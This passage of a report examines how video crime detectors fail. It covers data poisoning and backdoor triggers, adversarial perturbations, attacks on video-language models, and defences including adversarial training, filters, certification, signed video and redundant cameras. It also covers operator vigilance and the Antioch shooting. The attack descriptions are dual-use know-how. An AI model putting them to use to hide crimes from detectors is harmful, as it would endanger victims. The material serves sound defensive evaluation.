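Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from. One form plants a backdoor, which makes the model err when the video contains a particular feature, called a trigger. The model may work normally without the trigger, so good results on ordinary test footage don't rule out a backdoor.

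An attacker needs some way to influence the training data. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023) assumes that the attacker can add clips with a trigger and a false label, but doesn't know the structure of the model. A supplier of footage, someone who labels it or an intruder could have that kind of access.

In multiple-instance learning, a false label could cause missed events. If a robbery video is labeled "normal", its highest-scoring segment is probably the robbery, and training lowers that segment's score.

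One mislabelled robbery would probably do little harm, because the many correctly labelled robberies raise the scores of similar segments. Mislabelled robberies do more harm if they all contain the same unusual object, called a trigger, because the model can learn to give low scores to robberies with that object and high scores to all the others.

Poisoning can also succeed when the poisoned clips keep their correct labels. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) reports that such an attack succeeded more than 40% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. In UCF-Crime, 1% of the training set is 16 videos. However, the experiment used action recognition, and poisoning the same share of the data might affect a crime detector differently.

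*BadSAD* (2024) comes closer to crime detection. It presents what its authors believe is the first backdoor attack on image anomaly detection. The attack is designed to make the detector classify abnormal images as normal when they contain a trigger. No published study appears to have tested data poisoning on a video anomaly detector. A poisoning attack on crime detection is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much poisoned footage it would require or how many events it would hide.

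Systems that retrain themselves on live footage, as YUTELA does, need separate tests because missed events can gradually make the model less likely to flag similar behaviour. These tests should measure recall on a fixed set of abnormal clips after each round of retraining.

### How realistic these attackers are

Much of this research assumes an adversary with unusual skill or access. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) aim to close the gap between such research and practice. They argue that there is abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning.

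*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions. It cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such software, and notes that outsiders usually can't inspect or query the model. The same limits on inspecting and querying the model apply to a closed camera system.

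*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, including cases in which academics attacked real products without malice. These cases prove that an attack is possible, but it is often unclear who would want to carry it out. Most burglars, for example, would find it easier to wait for dark than to compute a jacket pattern that fools the detector.

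Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could instead make random changes and keep whichever work best. This method is more practical for malware than for street crime, because a malware author with access to the detector can test a file many times in private, while a burglar can't repeat a burglary hundreds of times and compare the scores. It is more practical for offenders who can obtain a copy of the detector.

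Offenders could also use a pattern that someone else had calculated. Tests by Xia and colleagues partly support this, since one pattern affected clips that were not used to design it. But the pattern failed on most clips, and its designers had full access to the model.

The lack of known attacks on surveillance cameras is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare than it may seem, because a system raises no alert when it misses an event. Even an investigator who later watched the recording would have little reason to suspect that the pattern on a coat had caused the miss. The lack of alerts makes it hard to estimate how common such attacks are, but it isn't evidence that they happen.

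Deliberate interference could still be important even if Apruzzese and colleagues are right. Hiding from view, covering a lens and disrupting a connection are simple tactics that need no gradients. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger systems. Testers of a street camera should therefore try a blocked view or a frozen feed on the whole system before they try a pattern calculated to fool the model.

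## Defences and the attacks they have withstood

Adversarial training is the main defence that researchers have tried on crime detectors. The training program perturbs each video so that the current model gets it wrong, then adjusts the model's weights so that it gets the perturbed video right. Nafez and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(V + δ, Y) ]

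V is the video, Y its labels, δ the perturbation, ε the perturbation budget, θ the model's weights, L the loss and E an average over the training videos. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model to resist it. The model learns to resist only the perturbations found by the inner step, so training against a weak attack gives weak protection.

### Why labels for whole videos weaken the training

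Multiple-instance learning uses only the highest clip score in a video, so an attack that follows its gradient targets one clip at a time. If three clips score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, the attack lowers the first clip's score until it drops below 0.85, then moves to the second. If the model scores each clip separately, a ten-step attack changes at most ten clips, however long the video. Someone attacking the finished detector can lower the scores of all the clips at once.

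Nafez and colleagues tried adversarial training. Under attack, the trained model's AUC fell from 87.3% to 37.1% on ShanghaiTech and from 79.1% to 26.6% on MSAD. Without adversarial training, the same model's AUC under attack was 2.0% on ShanghaiTech and 0.2% on MSAD. The training helped, but under attack the model still usually scored normal footage as more anomalous than footage of real anomalies.

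The FrameShield paper also applies its training procedure to existing detectors. On ShanghaiTech, RTFM, VadCLIP and UMIL still reached only 15% to 18% under attack. RTFM and VadCLIP keep their feature extractors fixed, so training can't stop a perturbation from changing the features that the scoring network receives. The paper attributes UMIL's low result to the use of the maximum score.

### How FrameShield trains on every clip

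FrameShield replaces the single label for each video with a label for each 16-frame clip. The labels come from three places:

- **Normal videos.** Every clip in a normal video is normal, so these labels are certain.
- **Abnormal videos.** An ordinary detector, trained on whole-video labels, scores each clip. Clips above 0.5 count as abnormal. Labels that come from a model in this way are called pseudo-labels.
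- **Synthetic anomalies.** The software picks a run of frames from a normal video, finds a prominent object and heavily distorts the area around it. It then moves the distorted area along a curved path from frame to frame. The software knows exactly which frames it has distorted, so these labels are certain too.

The loss sums the error over every clip, so the attack used in training can perturb all of them. Training also adjusts the feature extractor. It took about 30 hours on two high-end consumer graphics cards, plus about four hours for the ordinary detector.

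Adversarial training with pseudo-labels alone doesn't work well, because the detector that produces the labels is poor at locating events. If it labels a robbery clip "normal", the attack used in training alters the clip to raise its anomaly score, and the training then teaches the model to classify the altered clip as normal. Synthetic anomalies reduce this problem by adding abnormal clips with correct labels. The table shows AUC on UCF-Crime with each source of abnormal clips.

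| Abnormal clips used in training | Unaltered, whole set | Attacked, whole set | Attacked, abnormal videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomalies only | 72.6% | 68.2% | 39.4% |
| Pseudo-labels only | 83.1% | 71.3% | 15.4% |
| Both | 80.2% | 78.7% | 53.4% |

The synthetic anomalies look nothing like a robbery, but their movement affects how well the defence works. AUC under attack on ShanghaiTech fell from 87.1% to 72.4% when the distorted area stayed in one place. Better software for locating the object made little difference.

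The method is also sensitive to the cut-off for pseudo-labels. Under attack, AUC within ShanghaiTech's abnormal videos was 61.9% with a cut-off of 0.5, but 21.7% with 0.3 and 23.4% with 0.7. Nafez and colleagues consider 0.5 the natural choice for a yes-or-no label, but a developer without frame labels could not directly check whether it was right for a new set of cameras.

### What FrameShield withstands

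In their main test, Nafez and colleagues used the attack that had reduced undefended detectors to an AUC of 12% or less on UCF-Crime, again allowing changes of up to half a brightness level and 1,000 iterations. They then added two stronger attacks: AutoAttack, which combines several methods, and A³, which adapts its starting points to the model and concentrates on the segments that are easiest to attack. They also tested NES and Bandit, which used only the model's outputs.

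| Attack on FrameShield | AUC, whole set | AUC, abnormal videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 60.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 1,000 steps | 78.7% | 53.4% |
| AutoAttack | 72.1% | 50.3% |
| A³ | 71.5% | 48.7% |
| NES (outputs only) | 79.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandit (outputs only) | 79.3% | 57.7% |

On the whole test set, this is a large improvement over every undefended detector. The average gain is given as 71.0% in the paper's abstract but about 53% in its introduction, so the results for individual datasets are a safer basis for comparison.

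As the right-hand column shows, FrameShield could still tell many abnormal videos from normal ones under the two strongest attacks, but it was no better than guessing at finding the crime within an abnormal video. For a camera that watches one place all day, finding the crime matters more than classifying whole videos. On TAD, a dataset of traffic scenes, AUC within abnormal videos was 50.9% before any attack and 30.0% after the main one.

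These UCF-Crime results also cover only pixel changes too small for an 8-bit frame to store, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker changed pixel values by one or two whole steps.

### The cost on unaltered video

Adversarial training lowers FrameShield's performance on ordinary footage. When Nafez and colleagues trained the same system without perturbations, its AUC on unaltered UCF-Crime video was 87.8%, compared with 80.2% after adversarial training. The drop was about eight points on ShanghaiTech and TAD, seven on MSAD and under two on UCSD Ped2. A city using the adversarially trained system would have this lower performance all the time, even if nobody ever attacked it.

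TRADES is a training objective with separate terms for errors on unaltered video and for changes caused by an attack. It raised AUC on unaltered UCF-Crime video to 82.4% but lowered AUC under attack to 67.1%.

The researchers tested whether training with a larger perturbation budget helps a model resist larger changes. They could do this without pseudo-labels on ShanghaiTech, which has labels for every frame. They varied the training budget and attacked every version at 0.5/255.

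| Training budget | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked at 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.3/255 | 96.2% | 82.8% |
| 0.5/255 | 95.4% | 90.1% |
| 1/255 | 68.1% | 26.1% |
| 2/255 | 63.4% | 23.9% |

At budgets of 1/255 and above, the training became unstable and AUC fell sharply even on unaltered video. In a separate test with pseudo-labels, raising the budget gradually from 0.1/255 to 2/255 avoided the collapse, with an AUC of 88.1% on unaltered video, but gave no significant improvement over a fixed budget of 0.5/255. For now, the strongest published defence for a crime detector works at a budget where the attack itself is somewhat artificial, though a better training method may eventually solve this problem.

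### Filters in front of the model

A defence that needs less computation leaves the model unchanged and alters the video before the model receives it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Plinskiy and colleagues tested six such transformations on their action classifiers. The table shows accuracy under two attacks, averaged over the models. One is I-FGSM, a standard gradient attack, and the other is named after the researcher Korhonen.

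| Transformation | Under I-FGSM | Under Korhonen's attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 34.7% |
| Shuffling frames | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Flipping the picture | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 56.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 58.0% |

Rotation appears to work well against Korhonen's attack, but an attacker could instead choose I-FGSM, which leaves it with 14.0%. The median filter made the results slightly worse.

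The I-FGSM results imply that rotation also lowered accuracy on unaltered clips, from about 74% to about 68%. These figures are accuracy under attack divided by 1 − s, where s is the attack's success rate on clips the model would otherwise get right. That rate was 93.0% without a defence and 79.4% with rotation.

Even 14.0% may be too generous to the defence. In a non-adaptive test, the attacker calculates the perturbation for the original model, and the defence is added only for the final measurement. The test therefore measures only how well the defence removes a perturbation designed without it. For example, suppose a blur replaces four neighbouring pixels with their average. If the attack has changed them by +1, −1, +1 and −1, the changes cancel out. An attacker who includes the blur in the gradient calculation will choose +1 for all four, and the full change survives.

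Plinskiy and colleagues used adaptive attacks where they could include the defence in the attack calculation or approximate it. Their published table doesn't mark which results came from adaptive attacks, so the differences between transformations may partly reflect how hard each one was to attack. The tests of FrameShield don't have this problem, because its defence is in the model's weights, which the white-box attacks used.

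### Video-language models

For video-language models, a filter has to help with more than altered pixels. The model may never sample the frames that show an event, or may lose the relevant details inside its own processing. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing filters solve these problems in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*

One study tested 11 defences on five models, using five ways of hiding a harmful clip and three kinds of content: crime, violence and pornography. It ran each of the 825 combinations on 100 videos that had fooled the undefended model, and measured the share that the model detected once the defence was in place. In most combinations the model detected less than 10% of the videos, and in many it detected none. The best result among the 275 combinations for crime was 27%.

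The choice of model explained 25.4% of the variation in results, the kind of content 9.4%, the attack 7.9% and the choice of defence only 3.1%. The rest came from interactions between these factors, which the analysis didn't separate. A buyer would therefore gain more by comparing models than by comparing defences.

The filters fail partly because they work only on frames that the model has already sampled and can't restore the ones it skipped. Even if an event is visible in every sampled frame, a filter can't stop the model from discarding small details when it compresses each picture. Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the compression stage, and the result confirmed that compression was discarding the evidence. VideoPure, a filter that uses the movement between frames to clean whole clips, did no better because the sampled frames were too far apart to preserve continuous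 movement.

Most of the filters are designed to remove small pixel changes, but none of the five attacks used such changes. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether filters would have protected LAVAD or Holmes-VAU against Nafez and colleagues' attack. Adversarial training of the image encoder addresses that threat more directly, but Zhu and colleagues excluded such methods because they wanted to keep each model fixed. The recovery rate also does not account for false alarms, so a filter that made a model answer "yes" more often would look better than it was.

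### Detecting manipulated clips

A system can try to detect a perturbation, rather than resist it, and send the clip to a person. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming examples with a reference set known to be clean. It measures how widely the classifier's features spread and how they respond to a little added random noise. Adversarial examples often lie close to the boundary between two answers, so their features tend to be less stable.

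To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the software mixes the two sets, divides them again at random and recalculates the difference many times. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds, say, 95% of the random ones. That setting wrongly flags about 5% of clean batches.

Most of the tests used images. In a test on 65 videos from two classes of UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the method detected 81.5% of manipulated clips and raised no false alarms. Even 65 unmanipulated clips without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.5%. On a live feed at 30 frames per second, a rate of 1% on these 40-frame clips would mean 27 false alarms an hour.

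A bigger difficulty is the choice of reference. In the video test, the software compared each clip with clean clips of the same activity, but footage from a street camera doesn't come labelled by activity. If the reference is ordinary street footage, a real fight, nightfall or snow may differ from it even if nobody has tampered with the video. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger the test. They also report that the method withstood an adaptive attack, which most detection methods have not, though their main experiments were on images.

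Other software looks for fake footage inserted into a real recording. *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams* (2026) scores each frame for how fake it looks and flags those scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above the video's mean. This threshold keeps false alarms down, which the paper treats as more important than avoiding missed fakes, but it relies on fake frames being a minority. For example, if every real frame scores 0.1, every fake one scores 0.9 and 10% of the frames are fake, the threshold is 0.54 and the software flags all the fakes. If half are fake, the threshold rises to 1.1 and it flags none. With these scores, the method fails once fakes make up more than about 31% of the video.

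Software that looks for signs that a picture is artificial would probably not flag a genuine recording of an empty corridor that someone plays back while a burglar walks through.

### Proofs instead of attacks

A defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated political video, defines a measure that makes this limit clear. A fake counts as detected only if it would stay above the threshold after every possible change within the budget. Applied to crime detection, the measure would be:

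worst-case recall = share of abnormal clips x with s(x′) ≥ τ for every x′ within ε of x

Here s is the score and τ is the threshold. Unlike AUC, the measure counts missed events directly, and it allows only changes that 8-bit video can store. *CivicBench* sets the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate would be far too high for a street camera, but a tester could choose a lower one.

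An attack can only set an upper limit on worst-case recall. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 abnormal clips and an attack makes it miss 30 of those. Worst-case recall is then at most 50%, and a better attack might lower it further. A lower limit requires proof that no permitted change can make the detector miss a given clip. If such proof covers 20 of the 100 clips, worst-case recall is between 20% and 50%.

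The most widely applicable kind of proof is randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't easily change the majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved exactly how large a change the majority must withstand. For two classes, the certified radius is:

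R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Because the software has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee is statistical, but the method works with networks of any size or design.

A large enough radius R is hard to achieve for video because R limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of the 2.4 million pixel values in a 16-frame clip by 0.5/255, or half a brightness step, gives a total of about 3.0. A radius of 0.58 covers only about a tenth of a step per value. Covering half a step with p = 0.99 would require a noise level σ of about 1.3, which is more than the whole range from black to white and would obscure the picture.

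Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) note in *Smooth-Reduce* that earlier methods required training with large amounts of noise, which significantly reduced accuracy. Their method, which needs no extra training, classifies several patches of the input and combines the results. They report useful certificates for both video and image classifiers.

A stricter approach is to analyse the network itself. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) calculates upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius, the size below which no change can alter the model's answer. A successful attack gives an upper bound, a proof gives a lower one, and the two move closer together with more computation. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of certification methods, illustrates the technique with a video of a hammer throw.

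This technique covers only changes to optical flow, the estimated movement between frames. According to *NNV3* (2026), which describes a toolkit for verifying neural networks, a later method, VolumeStar, handles bounded changes to the video's pixels and works on networks that process several frames together. No one appears to have published such a proof for a crime detector. A proof for small pixel changes would not apply to a covered lens or a thief standing behind a pillar.

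### Checks on the camera feed

Crude interference requires defences outside the model, such as checks on the video feed. None of the attack tests above included these checks, so their value can be judged only from how they work.

| Measure | Routes it covers | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-feed alarm | A picture that stops changing | A looped recording, or slow or blurred video |
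| Tamper alarm | A covered, defocused or turned camera | Concealment within a normal view, and changes made after the camera |
| Signed video | Changes between the camera and the point where software checks the signature | The scene, a compromised camera, and the computer after the check |
| Overlapping cameras | One blocked, dark or disabled view | A fault or attack that affects all the cameras |
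| Other sensors | Some events that the picture doesn't show | Events that the sensors don't register |

A frozen-feed alarm compares successive frames and flags long runs of identical ones, which are suspicious because light and sensor noise vary slightly even in an empty room. Compression can remove this variation and make a still scene look frozen, so a better check also uses the time or running count that the camera attaches to each frame. Either check would expose the freeze that Mumcu and colleagues used to hide an anomaly, if someone treated the alarm as a possible attack. A short loop of old footage would pass the frame comparison because its frames change.

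A tamper alarm compares the camera's current view with its normal view. Fixed features such as a door frame or a kerb should stay sharp and in the same place. The alarm has to tolerate ordinary changes such as darkness, rain and parked lorries, so it may miss tampering that alters the view slowly.

With signed video, the camera calculates a short digital fingerprint of each stretch of video and signs it with a secret key. The receiving software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. Changing one pixel value changes the fingerprint, so video with an adversarial perturbation added on the network would fail the check, however small the perturbation. An old recording would still have a valid signature, so the signed data must include the time, and the receiver must check it. The system must also raise an alarm when signed video fails to arrive, because an attacker can jam the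 connection without forging a signature.

For a closed camera network, signing the video protects against pixel-level attacks with fewer drawbacks than adversarial training. It doesn't alter the model, so accuracy on ordinary footage stays the same, and it protects against changes of any size. It can't help a service that accepts uploads from the public, since the uploader may have perturbed the video before anyone signed it. It also doesn't protect against an insider on the computer that runs the detector. The case for adversarial training is stronger in these settings.

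### A second view of the scene

A signature proves that the video came from the camera, but it doesn't prove that the camera could see the crime. A second camera may capture what the first one misses. Pereira and Maia tested pairs of cameras, without an attacker, on PETS-2009, a dataset of staged crowd scenes in which people run, gather at a junction or walk against the flow. They trained a model on each pair, and the table shows the share of abnormal frames that it flagged from each camera and from at least one of the two.

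| Pair | First camera | Second camera | Either camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 23.5% | 46.2% | 48.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 23.5% | 28.0% | 49.1% |
| 1 and 4 | 21.4% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| 2 and 3 | 27.8% | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| 2 and 4 | 24.0% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| 3 and 4 | 28.8% | 22.3% | 45.4% |

Cameras 2 and 3 complement each other. Their separate results add up to 55.2%, so only about 5% of abnormal frames were flagged from both views. Cameras 1 and 4 mostly caught the same frames, so using both caught almost no additional ones. The number of cameras therefore does not reliably indicate redundancy, and an installer would have to measure the overlap.

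Recall was 28.7% for a model trained on camera 2 alone and 50.6% for cameras 2 and 3 together. AUC was almost the same in both cases (95.4% and 95.3%), so reporting only AUC would have missed the improvement. The test set had only 14 scenes, four of them abnormal, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Two cameras often share a network switch, a power supply and a model, and a failure in any of these can disable both views. A perturbation or an unfamiliar type of crime might also make the shared model fail on both feeds.

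Microphones, door contacts and thermal cameras fail for different reasons, which makes them useful partners for a video detector. The rule for combining them matters as much as the sensors. Suppose a video detector and a microphone each catch 60% of incidents, make independent errors and raise one false alarm every ten hours:

- If either can raise an alert, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of incidents and raise about two false alarms every ten hours. An attacker who disables the camera reduces recall to 60%.
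- If both must agree, they catch 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and raise very few false alarms. An attacker who disables the camera reduces recall to zero.

A model that combines sound and picture into one score may behave like either of these, depending on what it has learned. *RobustA* notes a lack of rigorous studies on how corrupted inputs affect such models, although cameras in the field are prone to corruption. A tester can get a first answer by switching off one input at a time and counting the events the system then misses.

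## What happens when no alert is raised

When a detector misses a crime, nobody in the control room has a reason to look at that feed, and help comes only when a victim or a witness asks for it. In a busy square this may delay help by a minute or two, but an assault in an empty car park or a fire in a locked warehouse can go unnoticed for hours, by which time it is too late to intervene.

The camera normally keeps recording, so the footage may still serve as evidence if someone knows to look for it. In a statement published by WPLN News, Omnilert, which sells gun-detection software, describes the use of most school cameras as "purely forensic" because staff consult them only after emergencies. If a theft goes unreported, nobody searches the footage, and the recorder eventually overwrites it. A search can also fail. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) warn that reviewers who follow a target from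 one recording to another are poor at detecting differences and often overrate their ability.

### Why the records show false alarms and not misses

Operators discover false alarms by checking them, but they learn of a missed crime only from another source, such as a victim's report. Similarly, in medicine, Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, explains that trials in working clinics can't reveal the true number of cancers missed when radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Radiologists don't know which cancers they overlooked unless a later scan or symptoms reveal them. Many missed cancers are eventually found, whereas a shop may never notice a missed theft.

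This makes a detector look better than it is. If it catches D incidents and misses M, and a share q of the misses comes to light, then:

apparent recall = D / (D + qM)

Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 incidents and people report 15 of the other 60. The records then hold 55 incidents, and apparent recall is 40/55, or 73%, although the true figure is 40%. If nobody reported any of the misses, apparent recall would be 100%. The error depends on how often people report that type of crime. Somebody reports nearly every shooting, so apparent recall for shootings may be about right, but for shoplifting it could be far too high.

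Anyone who tunes a detector from these records will tend to raise the threshold. A site might get 500 false alarms and ten true alerts a month at one threshold, and 100 false alarms and six true alerts at a higher one. The higher threshold raises precision from 2% to nearly 6% and gives operators about a fifth as many alerts to check. It also misses four more incidents a month, which appear in the records only if someone reports them.

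*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that alarm systems in safety-related work usually have very low thresholds, to minimise missed events. The resulting false alarms can make operators slower or less willing to respond, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon. An ignored alert helps the victim no more than a missed event does, but it still appears in the detector's records as a detection.

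Checking footage that raised no alert would correct the records, but it would take a lot of time. In the hypothetical city with 1,000 cameras and two incidents a day, a person checking randomly chosen footage would see about one incident in every 12,000 hours of footage.

### How well people watch without a detector

A fair judgement of a detector's misses must consider what the people it assists or replaces would miss. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time CCTV operators to watch a 90-minute video and detect four types of behaviour. They later added 31 novices, and divided the professionals into generalists and specialists by the surveillance they did at work.

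Participants in a 90-minute surveillance task detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. This detection rate appears to cover all 73 participants, although people sometimes quote it as the rate for the 42 professionals. The professionals as a group did not get worse during the task, but the generalists among them did. The novices also got worse, while the specialists held steady for an hour and then improved. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which also covers 42 operators and 31 novices, reports that the footage came from asset protection in heavy industry and that participants' attention came and went during the task.

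Half may be a generous estimate for real control rooms, because a test video has to contain enough target behaviours to measure. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in 100 did. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and want more evidence before they report a target. Crimes on a street camera are far rarer than one clip in 100. *See no evil*, a review of research on control rooms, also lists information overload, distraction and long shifts among operators' difficulties.

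Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on declining attention during long watches to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets as time went on. However, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes mostly improving performance over time among readers of breast X-rays. It suggests this is partly because an X-ray stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. A punch on a live feed is over in a moment, so live watching has more in common with Mackworth's task. Reviewing an alert is closer to reading an X-ray because the operator can replay the clip, which is an advantage of giving people alerts to check instead of screens to watch.

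### How people watch when software helps

Rogowitz, Topkara and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual evaluation of visual alerts in surveillance videos*, tested people on surveillance video with no alerts, with simulated alerts that marked 70% of events and included some false alarms, and with simulated alerts that marked every event but included many false alarms. Participants were more likely to respond to an event when an alert marked it. At first they also accepted many of the false alerts, and made almost twice as many false alarms as they did without alerts. By the later sessions they had learned to discount the false alerts. The trained participants had their highest precision with the most sensitive setting, which suggests that people can cope with a low alert threshold if they get enough practice. But the study had three sessions on separate days, and an operator who receives false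 alarms for months may learn to discount the true ones as well.

Missed crimes depend more on what people do when the software fails to mark an event. In earlier experiments by Kunar and her colleagues, untrained readers searched breast X-rays for cancers. Correct marks helped them, but when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing, they missed many more cancers than without it, because they had come to depend on it.

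Kunar (2022) tested whether showing the marks differently would help. In each condition, students examined 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. When the marks appeared from the start, students missed 26% of cancers. When they could choose to see the marks after giving a first answer, they asked for them only 34% of the time and missed 32% of cancers, though they raised fewer false alarms. In a second experiment, everyone searched first and then saw the marks. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared from the start and raised no more false alarms.

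Investigators could use this order when they search recorded footage, but it's hard to apply to a live feed, where the event may be over before the operator has finished a first search. It may also make the first search less thorough. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people searched less of a picture when they knew software would check it afterwards.

Operators are more likely to neglect their monitoring when a system is highly reliable, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more of the system's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Low reliability can also be a problem. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research finding that people may do worse with an aid than without one if it is less than about 70% to 75% reliable.

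In the hypothetical city, only about one alert in 1,500 was genuine. If each clip lasts ten seconds, only about one in 20 million clips without an alert contained an incident. Operators therefore learn from daily experience to doubt alerts and to assume that nothing has happened when there is no alert. This is a problem when their job includes noticing incidents the detector misses.

### Three ways to staff a control room

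A simple model shows when a detector with many misses is still useful. Let r be its recall, a the chance that an operator acts on a true alert, and w the chance that the operator notices an incident that the detector has missed. Then:

share of incidents caught = ra + (1 − r)w

In the table, the detector has a recall of 40% and the operator acts on 90% of true alerts. An operator working alone catches half of all incidents, which was the overall rate in the study by Donald and colleagues.

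| Arrangement | Noticed without an alert (w) | Incidents caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 50% | 50% |
| Operator with detector, watching as carefully as before | 50% | 66% |
| Operator with detector, watching less carefully | 20% | 48% |
| Nobody watching, someone on call for alerts | 0% | 36% |

The same detector raises the share of incidents caught by 16 percentage points or lowers it by 14, depending on how much operators keep watching the video. It breaks even when w is about 23%. The second row is probably too optimistic, because darkness and crowds hide events from people as well as from software. If a careful operator noticed only 30% of the incidents that the detector missed, that row's total would be 54%.

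The model also assumes that the operator can watch every feed. Someone with 200 feeds and enough attention for ten would catch about 2.5% of incidents without the detector. Adding the detector would raise the total to about 37.5%, and it would still be 36% if the operator stopped watching the feeds. Ending that watching would therefore do little harm, as long as someone still answered the alerts. In many places, nobody watches the feeds anyway. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that schools don't have people sitting in a room looking at monitors. Even a weak detector can help there, provided that its false alarms do little harm and the school doesn't drop other precautions because of it.

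Buyers have a financial reason to cut monitoring staff. TechnoLynx's *AI-Based CCTV Monitoring Solutions* puts the annual cost of monitoring 50 cameras at £160,000 to £200,000 with round-the-clock staff, £95,000 to £130,000 with software and staff who review its alerts, and £15,000 to £45,000 with software that alerts someone on call. These are a supplier's figures, and its table lists delayed response and "unhandled event types" against the cheapest option. Buyers do worry about staffing, though. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed the state's 24 school systems about all kinds of weapon detection and found that dedicated staff were the largest operating expense and the main barrier for most.

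### Is the detector only advisory?

An operator can look at the picture behind an alert and reject it, but has nothing to review when the system misses an event. Defenders of these tools can argue that they only advise and that a person makes every decision, but this reasonably describes only the cases where an alert is raised.

At ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, staff check possible guns before anyone calls the police. The company told Undark, for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that staff screens stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun, and that staff see no live feed from any camera. This protects the privacy of the people filmed, but it also means that the software alone determines which images staff see, so they can correct its false alarms but none of its misses. The same applies to any human oversight that begins only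 when an alert arrives, including oversight required by law.

Whether a detector is advisory therefore depends mainly on the staffing around it. If operators watch as carefully as they did before the software was installed, a miss leaves them no worse off. If the owner has removed the operators, help can arrive later after a miss than it would have with them watching. The detector is safety-critical in that case under NASA's broad definition, which covers failures that "lead to" harm. Under the narrower IEEE definition, a supplier could argue that the attacker, not the software, directly caused the harm.

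The "advisory" label is easiest to defend where nobody was watching before, because a missed event there leaves people no worse off than if they had no detector. That is no longer true once people rely on the detector, for example if a school reduces its patrols because it has one.

### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert software, which detects guns rather than recognizing activities, was running at the time but raised no alert for his pistol.

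The explanations differ slightly. The day after the shooting, a school district spokesman said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon wasn't visible and that the software had not failed to recognise it. The difference matters because missing a gun that is in the picture but too small to recognise would be a failure of detection.

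Omnilert later told WPLN News that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. The company said the same camera did trigger an alert when police officers arrived with their guns drawn, which would be good evidence that the software was working. Omnilert has an interest in this account because a wounded student is suing the company, but if it is correct, the failure was in camera coverage.

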